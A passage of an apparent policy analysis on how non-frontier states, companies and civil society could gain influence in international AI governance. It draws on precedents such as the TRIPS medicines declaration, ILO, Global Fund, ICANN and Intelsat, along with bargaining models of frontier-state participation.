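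The anthrax attacks may have strengthened the declaration, but they did not put the subject on the agenda. African governments had raised it months earlier, and campaigners probably deserve much of the credit for that. Brazil and India brought legal expertise and large generic drug industries. Developing countries had bargaining power mainly because the United States and the EU wanted to launch a trade round at Doha. Neither could risk another collapse after the failed Seattle meeting of 1999, and any member could withhold consensus.

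The declaration clarified rights that developing countries already had, and some used them. Thailand and Brazil issued compulsory licences for HIV drugs in 2006 and 2007. The declaration put off the harder problem of how to supply the many countries that couldn't make the drugs themselves. In December 2002 the United States alone blocked a compromise on imports because it wanted to limit the diseases covered. Members agreed on a complicated procedure the following year, but only Rwanda is known to have received medicine under it.

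In *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome*, Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023) use the medicines dispute to argue that the narratives developing countries adopt can shape international rules on AI. They also ask what would happen if those countries decided that highly capable AI was crucial to their development. A united coalition might then oppose safety rules instead of strengthening them.

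### Questioning a developer's safety evidence

Frontier developers usually publish their own test results when they release a model. A government that wants to challenge them needs specialists who know how testers can miss a dangerous ability, and computing power to repeat the tests. For closed models, it also needs the developer's cooperation.

| Question | What it takes to answer | Could states share the work? |
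|---|---|---|
| Did the testers try hard enough to get round the safeguards? | Skilled testers, computing time and access to the model | Yes |
| Do the safeguards work in Hausa or Khmer? | Fluent speakers with local knowledge | Partly, because each language needs its own speakers |
| Did the developer leave out unfavourable results? | A right to see internal records | Yes, if someone grants that right |
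| Is the remaining risk acceptable? | A political judgement | No, each government has to decide |

Even well-equipped institutes miss things, as Britain's did when it tested Fable 5's safeguards. More evaluators would therefore help everyone, including frontier states.

Few non-frontier states could do this work alone. Cai and Guan (2026) report in *The Differentiated Global South* that Africa has about 260 data centres, less than 6 percent of the American total. They argue that inclusion depends less on seats than on whether countries can evaluate models, regulate what their governments buy, build datasets and obtain computing power. This argument may also appeal to frontier states that would rather provide training than share decisions. The Basel Committee's new members learned a great deal without gaining much control. But a government that could not judge the evidence would probably struggle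 to use a vote on safety well.

Local evaluators could also find problems that developers overlook. Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan (2025), in *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries*, argue that general safety frameworks often miss risks specific to the place where people use a system. They cite a 2022 ransomware attack on more than 20 Costa Rican government agencies, which cost the country about 2.4 percent of its yearly output. A government with that experience might ask a developer different questions than a British or American tester would.

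### Regional institutes and paid delegations

Pooling would make expertise more affordable. If 15 Caribbean states could each pay for two specialists, none could run a serious testing programme alone, but a joint institute would have a staff of 30. Regional organisations vary in how well they use such resources. Panke, Lang and Wiedemann (2017) find in *Regional organisations in the UNGA* that small, well-equipped and long-established ones speak up more in the General Assembly. The Caribbean Community is among the more vocal and the African Union among the less, so a few subregional institutes might work better in Africa than one for the whole continent.

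However, Oxford Climate Policy's *Procedural justice and (in-) equitable participation in climate negotiations* points out that coalitions' common positions are compromises that may be far from what a particular member wants, and that coalition members are unequal too. A shared institute could avoid part of this problem by publishing its findings and leaving each government to draw its own conclusions. Kenya and Nigeria could then rely on the same tests, even if Kenya supported delaying a model that Nigeria was willing to accept.

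An institute of this kind could begin with models whose weights are public, including many Chinese ones, because nobody can refuse it access to them. For closed American models it would need the developer's agreement, and it would probably have even less leverage than Britain's institute. An international body could help by requiring developers' host states to arrange access for accredited evaluators. The body would also have to settle who paid. German funding did not stop the island states' advisers from supporting a demanding climate goal, but evaluators who depended on a frontier developer for funding might hesitate to publish a damaging result.

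Paid delegations would be simpler to organise. The first Codex fund suggests that occasional plane tickets are not enough. An AI body could instead pay for the same two or three specialists from each poor country over several years and limit how many meetings run at once. The money should come from the body's regular budget, so that no donor could withdraw it after an unwelcome vote. The second Codex fund was designed to cost $3.3 million a year, which would pay 33 AI specialists $100,000 each, before travel and computing costs.

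## Seats for companies and civil society

One reason to give companies seats in an AI body is that evaluators need a developer's cooperation to check a closed AI model. Developers also know the most about their models and would have to carry out many of the rules. But most of the leading developers are American or Chinese, so their seats could increase the influence of the frontier states. These companies do not always side with their own governments; Anthropic, for example, objected to the export order of June 2026. Civil society groups can offer small states expertise, but they have their own aims.

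Three bodies outside AI give non-state members very different rights: the International Labour Organization (ILO); the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria; and ICANN, a non-profit corporation in California that coordinates the internet's system of names.

| Body | Non-state share of the votes | What a decision needs |
|---|---|---|
| ILO conference | Half | Two thirds of the votes cast, to adopt a convention |
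| Global Fund Board | 5 of 20 | Two thirds of each of two groups of ten |
| ICANN Board | All 16 | Usually a majority, but 60 percent to reject governments' consensus advice |

### Employers and workers at the ILO

Each ILO member sends two government delegates, one employer and one worker to the yearly conference, and all four vote individually. Suppose all 187 members attend, every worker supports a proposed convention and every employer opposes it. The employers have a quarter of the votes, so they need the help of 32 governments to block it. If only governments voted, blocking it would take 63 of them. If the workers and employers all support a convention, they can pass it with the support of 63 governments, about a third. In both cases, a majority of governments has less control than it would if only governments voted.

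In June 2026 the ILO adopted Convention 193, which sets the first binding international standards for people who work through platforms such as ride-hailing apps and covers the automated systems that assign and evaluate their work. Labour Review's *The ILO Convention on Platform Labour* says that a meeting of experts in 2022 ended without conclusions, and that the ILO's Governing Body put a convention on the agenda in 2023 despite strong opposition from employers. Unions had campaigned for a convention for more than eight years, according to ITF's *Historic victory for platform workers*. Workers hold only a quarter of the Governing Body's votes, so they also needed the support of many governments.

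Human Rights Watch's *ILO Commits to International Standards on Gig Work* (2025) reports that the employers, the United States, India and Switzerland still opposed binding rules in 2025. A year later the convention passed by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions. China voted in favour, the United States voted against and India abstained, according to Dawn's *UN labour organisation adopts first treaty to protect gig workers* (2026). Since only eight votes were cast against the final text, the employers cannot have opposed it as a group.

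By then they had changed it considerably. The most contested article concerns whether a worker counts as an employee. The draft said that governments should be guided "primarily" by the facts of the work. The final version changed "primarily" to "mainly" and added "among other elements", which Labour Review expects platforms to use to deny that they employ anyone. The final version also dropped a provision that would have let unions request explanations of automated decisions. Labour Review writes from the workers' side, but the changes in wording are good evidence that employers influenced the content.

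The result was mixed for non-frontier states. Most of them wanted binding rules and got them over American opposition, though with China's support. A country that ratifies the convention must require platforms, including American ones, to tell workers how automated systems affect them. But the United States often declines to ratify ILO conventions, and a country could require this disclosure by law without a convention.

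A reserved seat also does not guarantee that the people most affected will fill it. According to Human Rights Watch, some platform workers could not take part in the early negotiations because their organisations rarely count as unions. People harmed by AI systems are usually even less organised than platform workers, and an AI body would have to decide who could speak for them.

### Civil society in the Global Fund

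The implementer group on the Global Fund's Board has seven seats for developing countries and three for civil society, one of which is for people living with or affected by the diseases. The donor group has eight seats for governments, one for private foundations and one for companies. The Board tries to reach consensus first. If it can't and all members vote, a decision needs seven votes in each group.

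The seven developing-country members can therefore pass a decision in their group without civil society's support, but only if they all agree. A single dissenting government can block a decision if the three civil society members join it. If civil society votes with the majority, blocking takes four governments, whereas three would be enough in a group of only the seven governments. Civil society thus strengthens whichever governments it agrees with, and donors gain no votes in the implementers' group.

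Non-state members have influenced how the fund works. In 2007, after proposals from their delegations, the Board began recommending that countries choose both a government body and a non-government one to manage their grants. Some donors also wanted an alternative to slow health ministries, so the change may not have been due to civil society alone. Ministries in recipient countries lost some control over the money, although the change may have helped people in those countries.

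The fund also requires countries to prepare applications through national committees that include people affected by the diseases. Most of these people would gain little from a seat in Geneva, but the committees give them a say in decisions at home. Neither they nor their governments can make donors pay, however. In 2011 the Board cancelled a whole round of new grants for lack of money.

### Governments as advisers to ICANN

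ICANN decides which endings, such as .com, internet addresses can have. Companies, technical experts and internet users choose most of its Board, directly or through a nominating committee. Governments have an advisory committee, which sends one non-voting member to the Board. If no government formally objects to a piece of the committee's advice, the Board needs at least ten of its 16 votes to reject it.

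A council representing domain-name businesses, other companies and non-commercial users develops policies for domain endings such as .com. When a large enough majority of the council supports a policy, the Board needs more than two thirds of its votes, or 11 of 16, to reject it. The council's recommendations are therefore slightly harder to reject than the collective advice of governments.

The dispute over .amazon tested how much influence that advice had. In 2012 the American retailer Amazon applied to run the domain, and Brazil and Peru objected because the name belongs to their region. The United States at first prevented the advisory committee from agreeing on an objection, but stood aside in 2013, and the Board rejected the application in 2014. Amazon appealed to an independent panel, which found in 2017 that the Board had relied on the governments' advice without properly examining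 the reasons for it. After talks between Amazon and the region's governments failed, ICANN let the company go ahead in 2019.

Brazil and Peru delayed one of the world's largest companies for years, something few non-frontier states have managed in AI. However, they could do so only after the United States dropped its opposition, and they eventually lost.

The United States also did much to keep other governments in an advisory role. In 2014 it announced that it would give up its oversight of the naming system, but it refused to accept any government-led replacement. Its contract with ICANN ended in 2016. Many governments, including China's and Russia's, had wanted to move this authority to an intergovernmental body. A state that hosts most of the important companies can use multi-stakeholder governance to give up formal control without passing it to other states.

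### Participation by region and sector

Anyone could join the mailing lists on which ICANN's community planned the end of American oversight. India's Centre for Internet and Society, a critic of ICANN, studied the lists in 2016 and found that fewer than a hundred people had contributed substantially. About four in five of them came from Western countries, and a large majority worked in industry or the technical community. If they misjudged what other regions needed, a state without experts who could follow long technical discussions in English had little chance to correct them.

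At the UN's yearly Internet Governance Forum, civil society is often the largest group, and many participants come from the host country or its region. The forum makes no decisions, so companies have less reason to send staff. High civil society attendance may therefore mean that little is at stake.

Written consultations draw different participants. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) reports that more than half of the written suggestions sent before the first Dialogue came from Asia and Africa, and that civil society sent more than any other group. Writing costs much less than travelling to meetings for several years, but the writer can't respond when someone else changes the text.

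### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026) describe in *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* how the AI summits have gradually admitted more civil society groups. Few such groups attended the Bletchley summit in 2023. At the Seoul summit in 2024, 16 AI companies made their own safety commitments, which gave them a part in the outcome that campaigners did not have. The Paris summit in 2025 set up a steering committee and working groups with non-state members, but their effect varied and access to the main summit was restricted.

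India went furthest in including companies and civil society when it hosted the New Delhi summit in February 2026. Its government created working groups and expert groups beforehand and approved preparatory events by many organisations. The main programme included civil society sessions, and the general public could attend. One side event brought together more than 400 people from universities, campaign groups, companies and governments.

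Hickok and colleagues find that these discussions had little connection to the negotiations between governments. Civil society could not attend on the day the prime minister spoke to heads of state and company executives. More than 90 countries, including the United States and China, signed the final declaration. It emphasised wider access to AI, which many developing countries wanted, but did not address human rights or set up a way to check whether signatories kept their commitments. The four authors are not neutral, because they work for organisations that campaign for more participation, but the declaration's omissions support their view that civil society had little influence on it.

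Each host also sets its own procedures, because the summits have no permanent secretariat. Large companies can adapt to a new host every year, but a small organisation in Nairobi or Dhaka may have to find money for travel to the next summit, in Geneva, before it knows whether it will be able to speak.

### The UN Dialogue

Some non-state participants helped prepare the UN's first Dialogue, in July 2026. Its co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, received 366 expressions of interest in leading the four thematic discussions, according to United Nations (2026). For each theme they chose one minister and one person from outside government. The ministers came from Gabon, Trinidad and Tobago, Costa Rica and Spain. Their partners were a founder of the software company Yellow.ai and the heads of DiploFoundation, Partnership on AI and Lawyers Hub Africa. These pairs helped finalise the programme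 and record the main points, so non-frontier states and non-state participants had a small part in setting the agenda.

In a letter that Derechos Digitales (2026) published in April, 32 civil society organisations had asked for at least half of the discussion time to go to non-government speakers, a civil society liaison to the co-chairs, and reports on how the organisers had dealt with each contribution. A campaigner from the Association for Progressive Communications gave a keynote address at the Dialogue. But five civil society coalitions concluded afterwards that chances for direct exchange with governments had been limited, according to Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026). They also asked for help with visas, especially for people from developing countries.

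Attendance was high, but the reported figures differ. Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) gives 2,200 participants, the co-chairs' summary gives more than 3,000, and EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) gives more than 4,200. The summary also counts over 1,000 non-government organisations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*.

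Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* points out that the summary carries less political weight because governments had no vote on it. The coalitions wanted the summary to call for bans or moratoria on uses such as mass biometric surveillance and social scoring. The summary's four areas of convergence, listed in UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, include human rights and the protection of children but no bans. Human rights were already in the Dialogue's mandate, so their inclusion is weak evidence of civil society's influence.

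The difference between being consulted and sharing in decisions will matter more in 2027, when the co-chairs of the second Dialogue, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, will lead the talks on "common understandings". Under the founding UN resolution, governments alone will agree on the text and need only take "into account" what companies and campaigners contribute. Non-frontier states keep their formal rights, and a very small one, Saint Kitts and Nevis, will help run the talks.

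### Allies of governments or of their critics

Civil society has helped non-frontier states most when the two wanted the same thing, as in the campaign for affordable HIV medicines. They agree on some AI issues. In their *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026), the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, two coalitions of Southern organisations, called for publicly owned computing power and greater responsibilities for richer countries. Many developing-country governments would welcome both.

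Non-frontier states are more divided over human rights. EJIL: Talk! notes that the statement of the Group of 77 and China, which speaks for most developing countries, did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom at the Dialogue. The EU, Australia and Uruguay referred to human rights law. A seat for civil society might therefore strengthen Uruguay's position and weaken that of a government that wants to use AI for surveillance. People living under such a government might welcome this, but the government would probably see the seat as a way for outsiders to interfere.

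Companies could also side with non-frontier states on some questions. A developer that wants foreign customers has reason to oppose export controls, although it would probably resist rules that delayed its releases or exposed its test results. Supporters of company seats argue that governments write unworkable rules when they do not understand the technology. Critics reply that companies can pay for staff at every meeting and use their seats to bypass governments that are trying to regulate them. The Global South Alliance's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) objects to putting companies and civil society in a single "non-state" category because they have unequal power and access. If the two groups shared a fixed number of seats or speaking slots, companies, which are better funded, could easily take most of them.

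How a body allocates company seats could matter more than how many it has. At the ILO, every country sends its own employer delegate, so American business has no more votes than Kenyan business. An AI body that copied this rule would mostly get companies that use AI, such as banks and telephone operators. They could report on how AI works in their own countries, but they would not know what a frontier developer had found in its safety tests. If the seats went to frontier developers instead, most would go to American and Chinese firms.

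Developers could supply that information without a vote if an AI body required their host states to make them answer members' questions. Civil society could have voting seats in a group with non-frontier states, as in the Global Fund, where four civil society and government members together can block a decision. Governments that distrusted campaigners might insist on keeping enough seats to win the group's vote when united.

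## Why frontier states join or stay out

Whatever rights an AI body gives to smaller states, companies or campaigners, it can do little about frontier AI unless the frontier states cooperate. A government will usually join when it expects membership to leave it at least as well off as staying out:

benefits of membership − cost of its constraints ≥ outside option

A frontier state will join an international AI organisation only if it expects to be at least as well off inside as outside. This is called the participation condition. The comparison includes security and prestige as well as money, so a government may join an organisation that loses it money. The condition also applies to non-frontier states, and it has to hold for as long as a member is free to leave.

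### A bargaining example

Suppose a frontier state and a group of other states could together produce benefits worth 100. Without an agreement, the frontier state would get 60 and the others 10, so cooperation adds 30. If the two sides divide that gain equally, each gets its outside option plus 15:

frontier state: 60 + 15 = 75

other states: 10 + 15 = 25

The mathematician John Nash's 1950 bargaining theory predicts this result when two equally skilled sides can transfer value freely. If the others can cut the frontier state's outside option to 40, for example by withholding equipment it needs, the gain from cooperation rises to 50 and the split becomes 65 for the frontier state and 35 for the others. The others get 10 more without withholding anything, provided the frontier state believes they would.

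Withholding equipment usually hurts the supplier too. The others could also try to improve their outside option. The table shows what happens in each case.

| Situation | Frontier state alone | Others alone | Gain from cooperation | Split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 60 | 10 | 30 | 75 and 25 |
| Others can withhold equipment at no cost | 40 | 10 | 50 | 65 and 35 |
| Withholding would cost them 10 | 40 | 0 | 60 | 70 and 30 |
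| Withholding would cost them 20 | 40 | −10 | 70 | 75 and 25 |
| Others build an alternative worth 20 more to them | 60 | 30 | 10 | 65 and 35 |

A threat therefore improves the terms only if it would hurt the frontier state more than the states making it. Building an alternative improves the terms as much as a threat that wouldn't hurt the states making it, but it leaves less to gain from an agreement. In the last row, the frontier state would walk away if it lost more than 5 from a new safety rule. It would accept a loss of up to 15 at the starting point and up to 25 under that threat.

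Any deal that gave the frontier state between 60 and 90 would leave both sides better off, so they can agree that cooperation is worthwhile and still disagree about its terms. The political scientist Stephen Krasner argued in *Global Communications and National Power* (1991) that the distribution of power had largely determined which of the possible deals states reached on communications.

The equal division also depends on what each side receives while they negotiate. If neither received anything until they agreed, some bargaining models would give the frontier state only 60, just enough to stop it leaving, and the others 40. But American and Chinese companies can keep selling AI during years of talks, so the equal division is more realistic.

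The example assumes that everyone keeps their promises. Suppose the others' 25 consists of future access to models, and they expect to receive only a third of it. They would then value the deal at about 8 and do better alone. An agreement may therefore fail if nobody can enforce its promises, even when the gains are large.

The model also has only one frontier state. In reality, the value of staying out depends on what the other frontier state does. The United States might accept a limit on its developers if China accepted it too, but see it as a serious loss if China did not. The non-frontier states are not a single player either, since each may prefer a private deal to a common threat.

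### Why the United States shared a satellite system

The United States could have developed satellite communications alone, but it shared control of the technology through the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization (Intelsat), which built the first global system of communications satellites.

In April 1961 the Soviet Union put the first person into space. Two days later, President Kennedy asked his aides how the United States could win the space race. One suggestion he accepted was to build a global satellite network, an area in which the Americans were already ahead, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). In 1962 Congress created a private company, COMSAT, to build the system with other countries.

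COMSAT raised $200 million from investors, as much as the estimated cost of the whole satellite system. Gilbert Carter, a State Department official who helped prepare the negotiations, recalled in an interview for the COMSAT History Project that some Americans wanted the United States to build the system alone and let foreigners use it. Forethought finds no substantial foreign pressure on the United States to choose an international system before it committed to one.

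The United States' motives were mainly political. American officials expected more credit abroad for a shared system than for one they imposed. They also wanted to reach newly independent countries before those countries turned to the Soviet Union. Kenny Grosselin, writing in *Space Force Journal*, finds that successive administrations prioritized this kind of cooperation over short-term economic gain.

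The likely alternative was a system owned by the telephone company AT&T, which favoured satellites that moved across the sky. Each ground station needed several expensive antennas to track them, an expense justified only on busy routes such as those across the Atlantic. A geostationary satellite stays above the same point on the equator, so a poorer country could use it with a single, simpler antenna.

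The United States did need some foreign consent. Other countries had to allow ground stations on their territory, and the International Telecommunication Union, where every state had one vote, had to set aside radio frequencies. Carter recalled that the Americans worried developing countries would refuse frequencies for a system they had no realistic prospect of using. At the union's 1963 conference in Geneva, the Americans let delegates telephone their UN ambassadors in New York through an experimental satellite. Like a geostationary satellite, it circled the Earth once a day, but it did not stay above a single point. Carter believed the demonstration settled the choice of technology.

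If so, developing countries' votes helped get them a system they could afford. But Carter was speaking more than twenty years later, and the US military had its own reasons for wanting geostationary satellites.

### Votes in the interim agreement

The United States kept the Intelsat negotiations out of the UN because it wanted weighted votes and expected developing countries to insist on equal ones. It negotiated first with Western Europe and Canada, then added Japan and Australia, partly as a counterweight to the Europeans. The Europeans negotiated as a bloc so that the Americans could not deal with them one at a time. They considered threatening to build a rival system, but they had no rockets that could launch one.

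The result was an interim agreement, signed in August 1964. Members' votes matched their shares of the investment, which negotiators had based on expected telephone traffic. According to the UK Treaty Series' *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), the founding shares were as follows. (Forethought gives the American share as 60.1 percent, but the agreement's own annex lists 61.)

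| Members | Share of votes, in percent |
|---|---|
| United States | 61.0 |
| European states | 30.5 |
| Canada, Australia and Japan together | 8.5 |

The governing committee tried to act unanimously. If it could not, the United States could win an ordinary vote alone. But on 14 important matters, including budgets, large contracts and the type of satellite, a decision needed the largest member's votes plus another 12.5, or 73.5 in total. The United States could block any of these decisions, since the other members had only 39 votes in total. It could not pass one without some European support, because the votes of Canada, Australia and Japan would raise its total only to 69.5.

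After 60 days without a decision, the number of votes the United States needed from other members on several of these matters fell from 12.5 to 8.5. This lowered the total required to 69.5, so the United States could proceed with the support of Canada, Australia and Japan even if every European state objected. Britain's 8.4 votes would not have been enough on their own. Europe could therefore delay the system and bargain over it for two months, but could not stop it.

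States that joined later could hold at most 17 percent between them, and every founder's share shrank in proportion to make room. This kept the American share above half. If newcomers had taken up the full 17 percent, they could have supplied the additional 12.5 votes without Europe. That would have given them some bargaining power, although they included Israel and New Zealand as well as developing countries. To get a committee seat, a member needed 1.5 percent of the votes, alone or with partners.

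Western European countries gained more from weighted voting than most of the world did (Slotten 2015, *International Governance, Organizational Standards, and the First Global Satellite Communication System*). Britain had explicitly taken the IMF as its model. So European governments had their own reasons to accept a rule that favoured the United States.

Partners also obtained technology. Their companies could win contracts roughly in proportion to each partner's investment, if they matched competitors on price and quality. Within the system, members could use inventions from jointly funded work without paying royalties. The agreement excluded information about rockets, which Europe would have needed most to build its own system.

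The Europeans accepted these terms partly because the terms were temporary. Carter said they feared permanent domination by American technology and expected to be in a stronger position later. The United States agreed to have less control later in return for a quick agreement and control over early decisions. Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and reached global coverage in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

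### What partners gained in the definitive agreements

Negotiations on permanent terms began in 1969 and took 27 months. Abbott Washburn, who led the American delegation for most of that time, described them in the COMSAT History Project's *Interview with Abbott Washburn* (1985). COMSAT cast the American votes and also managed the satellites, and other members wanted an international staff to take over the management. The members agreed that COMSAT would hand over some tasks at once and keep most of the technical management for another six years.

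The new terms, set out in the *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1981), took effect in February 1973. They limited any member of the Board of Governors to 40 percent of the votes, however much of the system its country used. A decision passed if at least four governors with two thirds of the votes supported it, or if all but three governors did, whatever their share of the votes. The United States therefore lost its veto and needed three other governors to help block a decision that the rest of the Board wanted.

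The United States also gave way on regional satellites. It had wanted a single global system, while European countries wanted the right to build their own. Under the compromise, a country planning a separate system had to consult Intelsat, which would judge whether the plan would do Intelsat significant economic harm but could only make recommendations.

Europe still depended on American rockets to use this right. According to a record published by the US State Department, an American official offered to help launch European satellites if Intelsat made no negative finding, even if the United States had voted against them. He could promise nothing in advance if Intelsat did object. The United States later launched the Franco-German Symphonie satellites on condition that their owners did not use them commercially. This restriction helped persuade European governments to improve their outside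 option by developing the Ariane rocket, which first flew in 1979.

The change in Intelsat's rules is good evidence of influence, because the United States gave up powers it had been using. But it had promised the renegotiation in 1964 and expected its share of the traffic to fall anyway. COMSAT's managers could also see that an organisation with 79 members, up from 69 at the start of the talks, would not accept American management forever.

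### How much developing countries gained

Intelsat's 1973 rules increased developing countries' representation more than their power. Each state had one vote in the new Assembly, but the Assembly dealt mainly with general policy, and many of its conclusions were only recommendations. The Board had about 20 seats for the largest investors, alone or in groups. Up to five more seats could go to regional groups of at least five small investors, whatever their combined share.

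Five states that shared a governor and each held the minimum investment of 0.05 percent would have had only 0.25 percent of the votes between them. They could gain more from the 40 percent limit on the American vote, because the Board divided any excess equally among the other governors. If the United States would otherwise have had 52 percent and there were 24 other governors, each governor would have received an additional 0.5 percentage points, which would have tripled the group's votes to 0.75 percent. But the United States and Europe could still have assembled two thirds of the votes without the group.

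Washburn thought that developing countries were satisfied with their representation, but he represented the other side in the negotiations. The material benefits to developing countries are easier to establish. Intelsat had to charge all users the same rate for the same type of service, so when competition on busy routes forced prices down, poorer countries paid less too. Slotten adds that countries could lease channels without joining. This protected them from exclusion but also reduced what they gained from membership.

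These benefits existed in large part because they served American interests. *The Future of INTELSAT in a Competitive Environment* (Johnson, 1988) described INTELSAT as an important instrument of US foreign policy because it spread telecommunications to developing countries. When the Cold War ended, the United States had less reason to support it. Private satellites and undersea cables had also given rich countries good alternatives.

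In 2000 a US law required Intelsat to privatise, and the process began the next year. Katkin (2005), in *Communication Breakdown?*, reports that this alarmed many developing countries, especially those without another international carrier. Investors bought the satellites for $5 billion in January 2005. A small intergovernmental organisation, ITSO, remained to protect service to poor countries, but it had no satellites.

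The new company signed contracts guaranteeing service to the most dependent countries, and Katkin thought they were unlikely to be disconnected. ITSO has had more trouble protecting its own budget. Its *DG Contribution to ToRs 1 3 and 5* (2025) complains that Intelsat refused to use the agreed funding formula and paid an arbitrary, much lower amount. Developing countries had kept an equal vote in the Assembly, but the industrial states no longer needed the organisation enough to preserve it.

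### What frontier states need from others

Forethought argues that the United States depends more on its allies for AI than it did for satellites. Allies could therefore ask for better terms, though they might also hold out longer. The table lists what other states can offer, with examples of states that can offer it.

| What a frontier state may need | States that can offer it | Main limit on its value in bargaining |
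|---|---|---|
| Chip supply | Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan | Suppliers need American technology and protection |
| Markets | EU, India, Japan, Brazil | Their own users lose services if developers leave |
| Capital | UAE, Saudi Arabia, Norway, Singapore | Developers can turn to other investors |
| Energy and sites | UAE, Norway, Canada, Kazakhstan | Many places compete for data centres |
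| Talent | India, Britain, Canada, France | Researchers can emigrate whatever their government wants |
| Compliance with common rules | States with large data centres or capable developers | States with little AI have little to restrain |
| Legitimacy | Large groups of states, such as the African Group | It matters only to a government that wants approval |
| Shared safety | States with skilled testers, such as Britain | Others benefit without giving anything in return |

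Chip supply looks like the strongest source of leverage. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips on ASML's machines, and nobody can currently replace either company. But the suppliers also depend on the United States. ASML's most advanced machines contain American components, and Taiwan and South Korea rely on the United States for their defence. Taiwan also has no seat at the UN. Trying to deprive American developers of chips could easily hurt the suppliers as much as the United States, in which case they would gain nothing by it in the example above.

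So far the Netherlands has used its position to support American policy. Under pressure from Washington, it has kept ASML's most advanced machines out of China since 2019. This shows that the Dutch government can seriously harm a frontier state's interests, but it has not used that power to gain a say over American AI.

Suppliers also have to consider timing. Forethought notes that the United States could build its own chip industry or eventually own enough chips. The Europeans accepted poor terms in 1964 because they expected to grow stronger. The Netherlands and Taiwan, by contrast, may have more reason to bargain now, before American factories reduce the need for theirs. The United States has less reason to offer concessions if it expects its lead to grow.

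The EU's large market lets it require foreign developers to follow its AI Act if they want to sell there. The UAE instead used its money and energy to gain access to computing power. In May 2025 it got an agreement on a vast data centre campus in Abu Dhabi with American chips, and promised in return to finance data centres at least as large in the United States. The agreement gave the UAE no vote on how the United States regulates AI.

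Other states' compliance could become more valuable if the United States and China agreed on limits for their developers. A company might try to train a forbidden model in a third country, so both governments would need the states that host large data centres to enforce the limits. The UAE, Norway or Kazakhstan could ask for something in exchange. A promise to comply from a state without significant computing power would be worth very little.

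Legitimacy mattered to the United States in the 1960s because it was competing with the Soviet Union for opinion in newly independent countries. Legitimacy is the only thing in the table that Haiti or the Gambia can offer, so their bargaining power depends on whether a frontier state wants their approval. A frontier state also has a safety reason to help these countries, since an attack prepared with AI could start anywhere. But a poor state cannot use this to bargain, because a threat to leave its own hospitals and banks unprotected would not be credible.

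### What the United States and China did in 2025 and 2026

The United States has mostly preferred to deal with countries individually or in groups it leads. In May 2025 the Trump administration dropped a Biden-era rule that would have sorted countries into three tiers of access to advanced chips. It then negotiated sales country by country, as with the UAE. *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), which the White House published that July, called for exporting complete packages of American AI to allies and countering Chinese influence in international bodies.

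In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies" to assert centralised control over AI. In line with that policy, the United States voted against the UN's scientific panel in February 2026. The panel has little power, but the administration may have feared that it would gain more, or may simply have seen no benefit in it.

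The United States still joins some agreements. It signed the voluntary New Delhi declaration and leads Pax Silica. These choices fit a government that believes it has good alternatives to an agreement but wants cooperation on particular problems. Its calculation could change if its developers had a serious accident or came to need foreign governments' permission to operate.

China has been much more willing to join and create international bodies. It supported the UN panel and founded WAICO. American export controls limit its access to the best chips, so it has more to gain from foreign partners and from rules that discourage such controls. It also wants support at the UN and customers for its models. But neither the UN bodies nor WAICO can currently delay the release of a Chinese model, so China's membership is weak evidence that it would accept constraints on its developers.

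China has also shown how a supplier can change American policy. In October 2025 it announced broad export controls on rare earths, metals needed to make chips, motors and weapons. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea later that month, China suspended the new controls for a year, and the United States suspended a rule that extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. Few non-frontier states could have made a comparable threat, because few control so much of the supply of something the United States cannot quickly replace.

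The United States and China began to discuss AI more directly in 2026. After a summit in September, the United States announced a bilateral dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account referred to keeping AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

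The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the US and Chinese leaders had agreed to always involve humans in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) notes that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. Other countries therefore have no agreed text they can use to hold either government to it.

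These talks between the United States and China address the concern that if one country restrains itself alone, its rival could benefit. No group of non-frontier states can solve that problem for them. The talks could also leave other countries out. If the incident channel worked well, the United States and China would have less need of a wider body for warnings, and nothing announced so far gives a third country the right to receive warnings sent through the channel.

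A deal between two powers can still start a wider negotiation. The United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1967, and non-nuclear states then obtained changes because the treaty needed their signatures. A limit on AI training agreed between the United States and China would give states that host data centres a similar opportunity, but a hotline between Washington and Beijing would not, because it needs nobody else's consent.

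### Bargaining power or a choice of patron

Competition between the United States and China could help other states if both wanted them as members. Suppose the United States valued a state's membership at 8 and China valued it at 5. The state could get a little over 5 from the United States, because China would offer up to 5. If China did not want the state, the United States could recruit it by offering almost nothing. Rivalry benefits a state that both want, such as Kazakhstan, more than a state that only one of them wants.

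Even so, a frontier state can outbid its rival with chips, loans or training without sharing any decisions. Switching suppliers is also expensive once a ministry has built its services around one. Frontier states may then stop competing for that country, and the terms it gets can worsen.

Cold War competition had similarly mixed effects. It gave the United States a reason to extend satellite service to poorer countries, but it also led American officials to resist separate regional systems, which they feared would help a Soviet network attract members. The Soviet Union launched its own organisation, Intersputnik, in 1971, but it stayed small, so most countries never had two equally good offers.

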